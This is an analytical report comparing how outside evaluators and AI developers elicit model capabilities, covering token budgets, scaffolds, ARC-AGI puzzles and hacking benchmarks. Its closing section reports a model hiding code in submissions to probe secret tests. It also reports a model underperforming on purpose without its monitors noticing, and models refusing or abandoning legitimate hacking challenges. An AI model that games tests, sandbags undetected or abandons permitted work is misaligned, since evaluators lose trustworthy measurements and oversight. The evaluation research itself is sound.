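The two sets of results may be compatible, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task with the time a skilled person would need. The number of tokens rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, doubling the human time doubles the tokens needed.

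AISI found that no model completed its attack on a company network, which would take a human 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At that rate, 5 million tokens would cover a task of about 3 hours 20 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on METR's tasks, so it would likely have failed most tasks that needed more than 5 million tokens anyway. The comparison is rough, because the tasks and scaffolds differ and METR warns against comparing token counts even between the models it tests. But it would explain why a large budget did little for that model and might do more for a stronger one.

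Models do seem to benefit from very large token budgets on very long software tasks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI notes that one recent model used up to a billion tokens on the benchmark and made progress that earlier models could not on tasks that would take an engineer weeks.

### What developers had already published

The idea that a program does better with more computing time is older than language models. Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, traces it to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, which searched through possible moves before choosing one. The course also cites Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, whose score on a set of competition problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when it generated many solutions and took the most common answer. The score stopped improving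 before 100 solutions, so further gains required a better way to use compute as well as more of it.

OpenAI found a gain from larger token budgets with o1, which it trained to reason at length before answering. In 2024 it published a chart of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes accuracy as rising at a constant rate with the logarithm of test-time compute. AISI reported the same relationship for hacking in 2026. Outsiders also knew about OpenAI's result, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduced the chart to discuss what it meant for policy.

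OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) contains more direct evidence than a chart about mathematics problems, which doesn't prove that OpenAI knew how much a hacking agent could gain from tens of millions of tokens. In this safety report, published on 18 November 2025, a day before the model's release, OpenAI wrote that compaction helped on long hacking tests. It had let the model use up to ten context windows "to ensure proper capability elicitation", and it credited the improved hacking results largely to the model's ability to work on long tasks. In its announcement the next day, OpenAI said it had seen the model work for more than 24 hours on a task in internal tests.

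Ten context windows could be close to 50 million tokens in an all-inclusive count, because an agent normally processes the whole conversation again before each action, and that text is counted every time. Suppose each action adds 2,000 tokens, and compaction starts when the conversation reaches 130,000 tokens, the threshold in AISI's later study. The model can take 65 actions before compaction, processing 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 65), or about 4.3 million tokens. Ten windows would then total about 43 million. OpenAI's actual figure could be well above or below this, but it was evidently testing with budgets far beyond a few million tokens.

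The same document reports a test by Irregular, the company that later worked with AISI on the March study. Irregular's scaffold supported compaction, but OpenAI says the company did not have time to experiment with it extensively. Irregular found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about as good at hacking as GPT-5, or slightly worse. The new model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. In OpenAI's own tests, the new model passed four simulated network attacks that GPT-5 had failed.

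The two organisations used different tasks, so compaction may not explain the whole disagreement, but OpenAI stated that Irregular's score could have been higher with full use of compaction. The developer had a method that the outside evaluator had not been able to use properly. OpenAI's safety advisers recommended that the company continue to make sure outside tests elicited its models' abilities well enough. Irregular may have applied something it learned from this experience in the March study, although neither organisation has said so.

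Compaction didn't help every outside evaluator. METR found no significant improvement over its usual scaffold. Apollo Research reran its longer tests with compaction and found that performance was slightly better overall but worse in some settings. An evaluator who tried compaction briefly on tasks where it didn't help could reasonably have decided that it wasn't worth using.

The evidence is less direct for companies other than OpenAI. Anthropic had built compaction into its own scaffolds, and its engineers almost certainly knew that agents often need long runs. But this doesn't show that Anthropic or Google had measured how success at hacking rises between 10 million and 50 million tokens before AISI published its curves.

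Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, made much the same case as AISI in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. He argued that single scores hide safety-relevant trends and that developers' safety frameworks should account for realistic use of large amounts of compute. The talk came after AISI's March study, so it can't show who had the idea first, but it suggests that someone who knew OpenAI's research well thought safety testing had yet to catch up with that research.

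### The budgets that developers report

Developers mostly don't state the budgets they used, though we might expect them to if they knew that budgets mattered. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources published up to May 2026, including developers' announcements and system cards, benchmark papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no limit on cost.

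The survey found no token limits in the sources it checked for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A few developers did give one:

- Anthropic allowed Claude Mythos Preview 1 million tokens per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0.
- Moonshot AI allowed Kimi K2 Thinking 96,000 thinking tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, with at most 120 turns.
- Zhipu AI allowed GLM-5.1 32,000 output tokens on SWE-Bench Pro.

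These limits count different things. An output limit excludes the text that an agent rereads, so a run with 32,000 output tokens could use millions of tokens in total. OpenAI's limit of ten context windows uses another unit, and converting it required several assumptions.

Anthropic's figure of 1 million tokens is the most informative, because AISI measured its 25% gain on software tasks from the same starting budget. An outsider with a larger budget might well have beaten Anthropic's published score for Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench. But AISI didn't run Mythos Preview on that benchmark, and we can't assume that the model would have gained as much as the six AISI did test. A higher score also wouldn't have shown that Anthropic lacked the method, since its announcement mentions another set-up in which tasks could run for up to four hours.

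The missing figures are a more serious problem for safety tests. If a developer reports that a model failed a set of hacking tasks, readers need to know whether the model lacked the skill or ran out of tokens. OpenAI's system card is better than most because it at least states the number of context windows. When a developer doesn't state a limit, outsiders can't tell whether AISI's criticism applies.

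### A new method, or a corrected measurement?

AISI and Irregular did not claim to have invented larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues describe their techniques as intentionally straightforward. Commercial products already included compaction, and allowing more tokens only requires changing a setting.

Their results don't quite establish that an outsider scored higher than a developer, either. The hacking tasks were private, so there were no developers' scores to compare with. AISI used at most 100 tasks from each public benchmark and allowed repeated answers, and it warned that its scores were not directly comparable with published ones. It showed that models score higher with large token budgets than with small ones, but not that developers had relied on small budgets. OpenAI had not done so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

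The evaluators' contribution was to measure how much hacking performance improved with each doubling of the token budget. They used tasks that developers could not have trained on and compared several companies' models under the same conditions. They also showed that a fixed token limit understates newer models' performance the most. A developer could have made such measurements of its own models at any time, and may have done so privately. But a developer would have more trouble comparing its models fairly with competitors' models, and readers would have more reason to doubt the comparison.

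This kind of knowledge is more useful to regulators than to developers. A government that believes a model's time horizon for hacking is 2 hours may make different decisions if it learns that the horizon is 14 hours with a token budget of about $10 a run. The developer's engineers learn much less from the same finding, because customers already run the company's agents for hours and the engineers can see in their own records what those agents achieve.

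The finding could still have persuaded developers' safety testers to use larger budgets. AISI wrote in mid-2026 that leading providers were adopting robust evaluation and reporting practices like those it recommends. It did not name the providers or say whether its own work had prompted the changes.

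## Have outsiders found general methods that beat the developers' own results?

Official evaluators are a small share of the people trying to get more out of AI models. Anyone can try with a public model, and 1,455 teams entered one competition for puzzle-solving AI in 2025. These people have no inside access, so their best results give an idea of what outsiders can find without a developer's help.

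### Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

Step-by-step reasoning is probably the most valuable elicitation method so far. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and within two months several users had independently found that they could have the model write out its reasoning before answering. This looks like a good example of outsiders finding a method the developer lacked.

Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, gave a different account in 2023. He said people at OpenAI had discussed the idea before the company trained GPT-3. He had also written in 2016 about models that would solve harder problems by reasoning in steps and splitting up the work. In his view, the method spread slowly after GPT-3's release because few people had access to the model and the method did not yet work very well.

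Someone who relied on published papers would get the history wrong. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) dates the method's discovery to 2022, when researchers at what is now Google DeepMind published results with it. In its account, the idea began as an outside program around GPT-3, became an internal OpenAI project called Q* and later Strawberry, and reached customers in 2024 as the o1 model.

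Both accounts could be partly right. Discussing an idea is much easier than showing that it works on many tasks, and the 2022 results may have persuaded OpenAI to invest more in it. Christiano was in a good position to know, though his account is a recollection rather than a dated document. He offered it while arguing that evaluators should publish more, a position that is easier to defend if developers already know what outsiders discover.

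So GPT-3's users probably did not find a method new to OpenAI. OpenAI may have adopted something from the 2022 research, but the foundation cites no evidence of a link. Neither account compares an outsider's score with OpenAI's own, so the case also does not support the claim that outsiders get higher scores.

### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tests commercial models and outsiders' systems on the same unpublished puzzles, called the semi-private set, which makes ARC-AGI unusually good for comparing them.

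In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also led the study of password-locked models, tried the puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4o. He described the method in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024). GPT-4o wrote thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule. Greenblatt ran every program on the examples and kept those that got all of them right. He then ran the remaining programs on the new grid and submitted the three most common outputs.

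Suppose that in every example a shape falls to the bottom of the grid. A program that moves the shape down three rows works on the first example, where the shape starts three rows up, but fails on the second, where it starts five rows up. A program that moves the shape until it reaches the bottom passes every example. GPT-4o can write hundreds of wrong programs without harm, as long as it writes the right one at least once and few wrong programs pass by luck.

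With his first prompt and 1,024 programs per puzzle, Greenblatt solved 25% of a sample of 100 public puzzles. A better prompt, with clearer descriptions of the grids, raised the score to 30% with the same number of programs. Combining about 5,000 programs from several prompts gave 37%. He then took the 12 most promising programs for each puzzle, showed GPT-4o what they had produced, and collected about 3,000 attempts to fix them. This raised the score from 37% to 50%, with a standard error of 5 points.

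Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. From this trend, Greenblatt estimated that his first prompt would have needed 1.5 million programs to reach 50%, about 180 times as many as he used. By this measure, six days of work on prompts and revisions improved the score as much as using 180 times the compute on each puzzle would have. The estimate is rough because it extends the trend far beyond anything he tested.

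On the semi-private set, a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle scored 43%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* puts its cost at $40,000.

This result only weakly supports the higher-score claim. Greenblatt got far more out of GPT-4o than he had in his first attempt, but there was apparently no OpenAI score to beat, since according to ARC Prize (2025) the big developers began reporting ARC-AGI results around 2025. The result does not support the new-method claim, because Greenblatt compared his approach to the one DeepMind had used for AlphaCode in 2022. He also said he would not have published if he had expected his work to advance AI substantially.

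The similarity between o1's results and Greenblatt's is poor evidence that OpenAI copied him. OpenAI announced o1 only three months after his results, and ARC Prize described the relationship between o1's accuracy and its compute as "extremely similar" to the one in his results. But ARC Prize also explained that almost any search shows this pattern if something can check the answers.

Another outsider, Jeremy Berman, used Greenblatt's work. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman wrote that Greenblatt's post had made him wonder how much further he could push existing models. He had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs and then repeatedly revise the best ones. He scored 53.6% on the semi-private set for $2,900, about a fourteenth of Greenblatt's cost.

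OpenAI overtook them both in December 2024, when its o3-preview model scored over 75%, as The Decoder reported. The model cost about $200 per puzzle. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 75% for about $0.49 per puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

### Poetiq and Gemini 3

In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules. In November, Poetiq, a small company, announced that it had used Gemini 3 Pro to get the best result so far. Its system is what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop. The model proposes a solution, a program checks it against the examples, and the model uses the errors to write a better one. This repeats until a solution gets every example right or the system stops.

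ARC Prize checked the result on the semi-private set. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% alone, at $0.81 per puzzle, and 54% with Poetiq's loop, at about $31. Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own mode for spending more compute on hard problems, scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq therefore beat Deep Think by 9 points for about 40% of the price.

This is good evidence for the higher-score claim, because the same organisation tested both systems on the same hidden puzzles. But Google designed Deep Think to answer all kinds of questions, while Poetiq's loop depended on having examples to check each attempt against. ARC Prize described the refinement programs of the time as specific to one domain. The result shows only that Poetiq beat the product Google sold. A few Google engineers told to maximise this one score might have matched Poetiq in a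 week.

The loop also worked with a model other than Gemini. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle. ARC Prize had measured that model at 37.6% by itself.

It is harder to argue that the method was new. Greenblatt had published a single round of revision in 2024, and Berman and another outsider, Eric Pang, had published full refinement loops before Poetiq. Reasoning models also revise their own answers as they think. Poetiq's particular prompts and code may have been better than anything Google had, but none of these sources indicates what Google had tried.

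Outsiders' leads on the first two versions of ARC-AGI were short, and got shorter. All the outsiders' scores in this table are from the semi-private sets:

| Outsider | Benchmark | Score | Date | Developer's model that passed it | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | ARC-AGI-1 | 43.0% | 17 June 2024 | o3-preview, December 2024 | About 6 months |
| Berman | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.6% | 18 December 2024 | o3-preview, December 2024 | Under 2 weeks |
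| Pang | ARC-AGI-2 | 26.0% | 1 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | About 11 weeks |
| Berman | ARC-AGI-2 | 29.4% | 16 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | About 9 weeks |
| Poetiq | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | 20 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Under 6 weeks |

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%, according to IntuitionLabs, only just passing Poetiq. OpenAI is very unlikely to have reached this score by copying Poetiq, because a company that releases a model in December has done most of the training before late November, when Poetiq made its announcement. There is also no sign that Google adopted the loop. ARC Prize forecast that general versions of these methods would move "behind the API", meaning into the products that developers sell.

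Outsiders can also renew a short lead by putting their program around each new model as soon as it comes out. Poetiq soon reported 75% with GPT-5.2, about 20 points above the model's score alone, though The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* points out that this result did not come from the official semi-private test. By June 2026 an ordinary model had passed that score too. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November, which leaves very little for an outside program to add.

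### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can choose from a few actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. At launch, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games.

These scores are unusually sensitive to efficiency. For each level, the formula divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI took, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 12 scores 69%. A scaffold that reduces wasted moves can therefore nearly triple a model's score on a level the model could already finish.

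Many outsiders had the model write a working copy of the game. Suppose pressing a key moves a blue square up one row. The model writes a program with this rule and replays every move so far to check that the program predicts what happened. When the square hits a wall and stops, the prediction is wrong, so the model adds a rule about walls. It can then try hundreds of plans inside its copy and play only the best one in the real game. The formula doesn't count moves made in the copy.

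*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of this kind called Schema. In July 2026 Schema scored 95.35% on the 25 public games with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 99% with two Claude models. That month OpenAI published its own score of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same games.

The 57-point gap is the largest between an outsider and a developer in these cases, but the comparison is much less fair than Poetiq's. Zeng and colleagues reported their own scores, and if a game went badly, they ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. OpenAI only wanted to show how the model did with its usual settings and did not try to build a program for these games.

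Anyone can also study the public games before testing on them. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games and then tested the scaffolds on games the researchers had not seen. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that success on familiar games did not carry over to new ones.

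Later competition results were better for outsiders. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a team called Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 contest, which uses hidden games, with a score of 72.56%. The winning systems had to be open source and run offline, so none could use a leading commercial model. At an earlier stage of the contest, Tufa Labs was using a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The best score ARC Prize lists for a DeepSeek model without outside help is 5.81%. The games and models differ, but a gap that large suggests outsiders can get much better results from open-weight models than a plain test does, at least when they work on one benchmark for months.

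### When the developer corrects the evaluator

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games in ARC Prize's standard test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the test program, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The program also deleted the oldest moves once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, which raised the score to 38.3% and cut the number of output tokens to a sixth.

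Both settings were already standard in ChatGPT and Codex, so here the outside evaluator had weaker elicitation than the developer. OpenAI said ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model had inspired it to look into this, so the outsider still helped by publishing a surprising failure.

ARC Prize avoids company-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since adopted the developer's method alongside its own and begun to publish both kinds of score. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the standard test and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

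GPT-6 Astra also ended the outsiders' lead on these games. The lead had lasted about seven weeks, since mid-July, when an agent by Sergey Rodionov reached 99.0% on the public set by building and checking a copy of each game. Such outside work can still depend on a developer's scaffold. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four agent designs to find out which part of the agent mattered, and all four ran on OpenAI's Codex.

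When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote copies of the games, along with search programs and planners. Outsiders had built scaffolds to make earlier models do this. OpenAI may have trained the model on similar tasks, or the model may have worked it out from its general programming skill. Neither explanation would require OpenAI to have read about the outsiders' agents.

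### Models that design their own scaffolds

All these outsiders needed some skill. Greenblatt wrote long worked examples by hand and spent days improving his descriptions of the grids. AI systems now do part of this work.

The simplest general method is automatic prompt-writing. With tools such as DSPy and GEPA, a model reads records of failed attempts, suggests a change to the prompt, and keeps the change if the score improves. ARC Prize thought these tools could produce general improvements in many fields, if attempts can be scored.

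Such a search can easily mislead the evaluator. Suppose a tool tries 50 prompts on 40 tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 8 points, so the best of the 50 prompts will typically score about 68% by chance. That prompt is no better than the others and would score about 50% on fresh tasks.

Other systems redesign the whole scaffold. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that lets a model rewrite its own prompt, store memories, create reusable skills and start subagents while it plays. In the early and middle parts of two Pokémon games, it was about as efficient as a hand-designed scaffold. The system scored 20.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games in June 2026, for $774. A second system, which built up its team of agents and their skills from records of earlier games, had scored 12.3% in April for $5,300.

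Scaffolds designed by people did better on the same games at around that time. The Duke team's agent had reached 50.2% in March. The comparison is loose because the systems used different models and budgets. Both automatic systems beat the scores of under 1% that models had at launch, but the models got those scores on harder games and without a scaffold. The automatic systems' results are weak evidence for the higher-score claim, and they don't show what developers knew or adopted.

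Human design may also be losing some of its value. According to ARC Prize (2026), Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt its model, which did better when it could improvise.

Automatic scaffold design could narrow the gap between outsiders and developers because it would let anyone buy what now takes a rare skill. An evaluator with one week and no prompting expert could have a model try hundreds of scaffolds overnight. The evaluator could also use the best public model from any company to design a scaffold for the model being tested. This would help most with tests before release, when evaluators have the least time, as long as the developer allows enough queries.

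Using models to design scaffolds could widen the gap between developers and outsiders if better models design much better scaffolds. Developers can use their strongest models for months before anyone else gets them, and can train a useful method into the next model. Outsiders would then always be designing scaffolds with older models than the developers use.

The advantage of a better scaffold designer depends on how much a scaffold can still improve results. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning turned off and 98.6% with reasoning at the maximum, so a better scaffold could have added only a few points. Scaffolds can add more on harder tasks, where a developer's private models might find improvements that public ones miss. Automatic design probably narrows the gap between outsiders and developers for models already on sale, because outsiders can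 use the same models to design scaffolds. It probably favours the developer when a model is unreleased, because the developer has more time with the model and can use it to improve itself.

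## Do evaluators get more out of models on hacking and biology?

Developers work hardest on the skills that customers pay for, such as programming and office work. Outside evaluators care more about skills that could cause a disaster, and they employ security and biology specialists to test for them. If outsiders ever know better than a developer how to get the most out of its model, it is probably in hacking or biology.

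### Who has more reason to try?

A company that sells a coding agent hears from customers when the agent fails, and its engineers can fix the prompt, the tools or the model. It gets much less feedback on hacking or virology because its safeguards block many of those requests. Its safety testers have fewer examples to learn from as a result, and may have to use a scaffold that colleagues built for ordinary software. By contrast, UK AISI designs hacking tests with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and Irregular specialises in such tests.

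One weakness of this argument is that hacking is largely programming. *InterCode* (2023), which introduced an early set of hacking tasks, lists the skills these tasks require: knowing several programming languages, dividing a goal into parts, planning the steps, and changing the plan when it fails. Developers train models to do all of this for coding customers. Hacking also suits reinforcement learning, since a program can usually check whether an attack worked.

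Dangerous skills have also become products. In August 2026 OpenAI began offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). OpenAI also has a life-science model, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers tests of medicinal chemistry and genomics alongside tests of biological risk. The commercial argument was probably stronger in 2024, before these products existed.

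Developers can hire specialists too. If getting more out of a model takes knowledge of the field, such as which debugger the model needs, specialists have an advantage whether they work for a developer or an outside evaluator. If it takes something general, such as allowing more attempts, any careful tester can do it. Results from 2024 on two hacking benchmarks give some evidence about what limits models.

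### InterCode-CTF: a nonprofit and Google DeepMind

In a capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, the player must find a hidden string of text, for instance by breaking a cipher or exploiting a flaw in a program. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such challenges from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model had solved 24 of 81 challenges, or 30%. That December Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported a score of 81 out of 85, or 95%.

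Palisade never tested Gemini, however. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, used OpenAI's newer GPT-4o, with o1-preview to write plans. To separate the effect of elicitation from the effect of the model, we need several results for one model, which the paper also provides:

| Set-up | Attempts per challenge | Solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic scaffold | 1 | 26 (31%) |
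| GPT-4o, basic scaffold | 10 | 43 (51%) |
| GPT-4o, improved ReAct scaffold | 5 | 78 (92%) |
| GPT-4o, improved ReAct scaffold, plans by o1-preview | 5 | 81 (95%) |

With the basic scaffold and one attempt, GPT-4o scored about the same as Gemini had in DeepMind's test, so changing the set-up of a single model reproduces most of the gap between the two organisations. Some of the gain came from retries, which took GPT-4o from 26 challenges to 43. The improved scaffold added another 35, or 41 percentage points, with half as many attempts. Gemini 1.0 might not have gained as much, because weaker models may make poorer use of a scaffold. GPT-4o mini solved 71 challenges with the best set-up.

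Turtayev and colleagues also changed one part of their best set-up at a time. Removing the extra hacking tools and software packages cost only 3 challenges. Cutting the limit from 30 turns to 10 cost 4. Apart from the switch to GPT-4o mini, the largest loss, 8 challenges, came from giving up "structured output", an OpenAI feature that makes a model reply in a fixed format, so that its commands run properly. Knowledge of hacking therefore contributed less than a general feature that the developer itself had supplied. (The parts may overlap, so these losses don't add up to the total gain.)

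The final score may be somewhat too high. Palisade improved its agent by studying its failures on the same challenges it used for the reported score, which AISI's protocol warns against. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. On one challenge, the agent went to a different challenge's website and submitted that challenge's flag. When Palisade asked the agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of those looked easy enough to solve in a turn or two, but the test did not settle whether the models had seen answers in training. Palisade still thought the improvement was real.

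The case shows that DeepMind's set-up, or one like it, could make a model look far weaker at hacking than it was. It doesn't show an outsider getting more out of a model than its developer did, since DeepMind built Gemini and Palisade tested GPT-4o. The method wasn't new either, because ReAct was already well known and Palisade described its own approach as simple. Researchers now mostly use the benchmark to test much smaller models, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

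### CyberSecEval 2: Google's security team and Meta

In the second case, the specialists worked for a developer. Meta released a set of security tests in April 2024 and ran them on models from several companies (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024, *CyberSecEval 2*). In two groups of tests, the model read the source code of a C++ program and had to find an input that would exploit a flaw in it. All the models did badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence in their current state.

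Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, thought Meta's set-up was to blame. The model had to answer immediately in a fixed format, without writing out its reasoning or running anything. The team's Glazunov and Brand (2024) built a scaffold called Naptime that let the model reason, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Naptime also checked automatically whether each attempt had worked.

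Project Zero announced that it had raised the top score from 0.05 to 1.00 on the "buffer overflow" tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on "advanced memory corruption". The second comparison mixes models. The 0.76 belongs to GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, so the 0.24 must have come from some other model. Glazunov and Brand also found that some of the memory tests had an easy, unintended solution, and they ran those tests again after removing it. The results for GPT-4 Turbo alone, with the repaired memory tests, are less dramatic:

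| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, best of 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, best of 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

All the scores in the memory column use a more reliable way of detecting crashes. Switching to it raised the score for a single attempt with Meta's prompt from 0.12 to 0.26, with no change to what the model did.

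On buffer overflows, retrying with Meta's prompt could not have matched the scaffold's results. Every success with that prompt was partial, with the model producing an input of about the right length by chance, and Project Zero expected scores from such guesses to level off near 0.50. On memory corruption, Naptime added only 6 points with one attempt and 23 with twenty. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime with one attempt, scoring 0.22 compared with 0.27.

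Some of the gain came from security expertise, since Glazunov and Brand modelled Naptime's tools on how human researchers work. But they did not measure the effect of each part separately, and much of the improvement may have come from letting the model think and run code, which any evaluator would allow today. Meta's prompt also never mentioned that the program had a vulnerability to exploit. When Project Zero added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 on buffer overflows with 20 attempts.

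Google built the Gemini models but not GPT-4 Turbo, yet it got a higher buffer-overflow score from GPT-4 Turbo than from Gemini 1.5 Pro. There is no sign that inside knowledge of Gemini helped. Meta didn't build GPT-4 Turbo either, so the result doesn't compare an outsider with the model's developer. In both benchmark cases, the lower score came from a rough set-up and the higher one from a team that took more trouble, which was a nonprofit in one case and part of an AI developer in the other.

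### Have developers' own safety tests improved?

Critics argued in 2024 that developers' elicitation for safety tests was quite basic, and that Meta's was especially poor. They noted that in the next version of CyberSecEval, Meta acknowledged the problem Project Zero had found but still did no elicitation. They asked developers to describe their scaffolds, or at least to show that they were good by running the same model in the best open-source alternative.

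This is less true of OpenAI now. Its hacking tests in late 2025 already ran across several context windows. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version of the model without safeguards and an outside assessors' guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological ability, the top two levels of the company's risk scale.

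OpenAI's conclusions about hacking also suggest that it is no longer underestimating its models badly. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its coming Astra model had done well enough in preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level. In September the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated the model Critical. Irregular had tested the model for OpenAI, so the rating may rest partly on outside work. A top rating also can't reveal a modest elicitation gap, because the model would get the same rating if a better scaffold raised its score somewhat.

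Developers still make the same kind of error as evaluators. On 22 September OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly. We can also infer little about other companies from the improvement at OpenAI.

### Finding weak elicitation in transcripts

A transcript, the record of everything a model wrote and every tool it used, often shows whether the model failed for lack of skill or because of the set-up, which a score alone can't show. In 2025 AISI published a study of 6,390 transcripts from its private hacking challenges. Nine models from two developers, which AISI called A and B, attempted 71 challenges ten times each. All the models ran in a ReAct scaffold with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

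AISI began by reading some failed attempts from ten challenges. It then counted features of the whole collection, such as the number of messages and tool calls, and had another model look for particular statements in a sample. Three kinds of problem appeared:

- **Refusals.** In about 30% of its attempts, model B4 did almost nothing but refuse. It sent most of the refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.
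- **Giving up.** Models A1, B1, B2 and B3 often stopped using their tools and declared the challenge impossible, asked for more information, or gave instructions to a user who wasn't there.
- **Unused reasoning.** AISI had set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model, but A3 and A4 barely used it.

Refusals lower a score more when they are concentrated on certain challenges than when they are spread randomly across attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each challenge whenever it tries, and gets ten attempts at each. If it always tries, it solves about 89% of challenges at least once. If it refuses a random 30% of attempts, its chance per attempt falls to 14%, and it solves about 78%. If it refuses every attempt at 30% of the challenges, it solves only about 62%. Someone who saw only that final score could not tell whether the model had refused some challenges or was worse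 at hacking.

AISI did not fix these problems and rerun the models, so we don't know how many more challenges the models could have solved, though AISI thought B4 might have done much better. METR calls such failures spurious if a small change to the prompt or a version of the model without safeguards would prevent them. A developer testing its own model would have a version without safeguards from the start, and would probably know how to switch on the model's reasoning.

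Transcript analysis is therefore mostly a way for evaluators to catch their own mistakes. Developers can do it just as well, and have easier access to the model's raw reasoning. The analysis is also affordable. Running ten searches over 90 failed attempts cost AISI about £300, so searching all 6,390 would cost roughly £21,000 if the rest were as long. Counting messages and tool calls costs almost nothing, and was enough to expose B4.

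Reading transcripts can also lower a score, if it reveals cheating. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In some attempts, the model hid code in its submissions to learn about the secret tests. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted attempts that involved cheating.

Reading transcripts will also become less reliable if models learn to hide what they are doing. OpenAI reported that when researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without its monitors noticing. In a transcript, that underperformance would look like a genuine failure.

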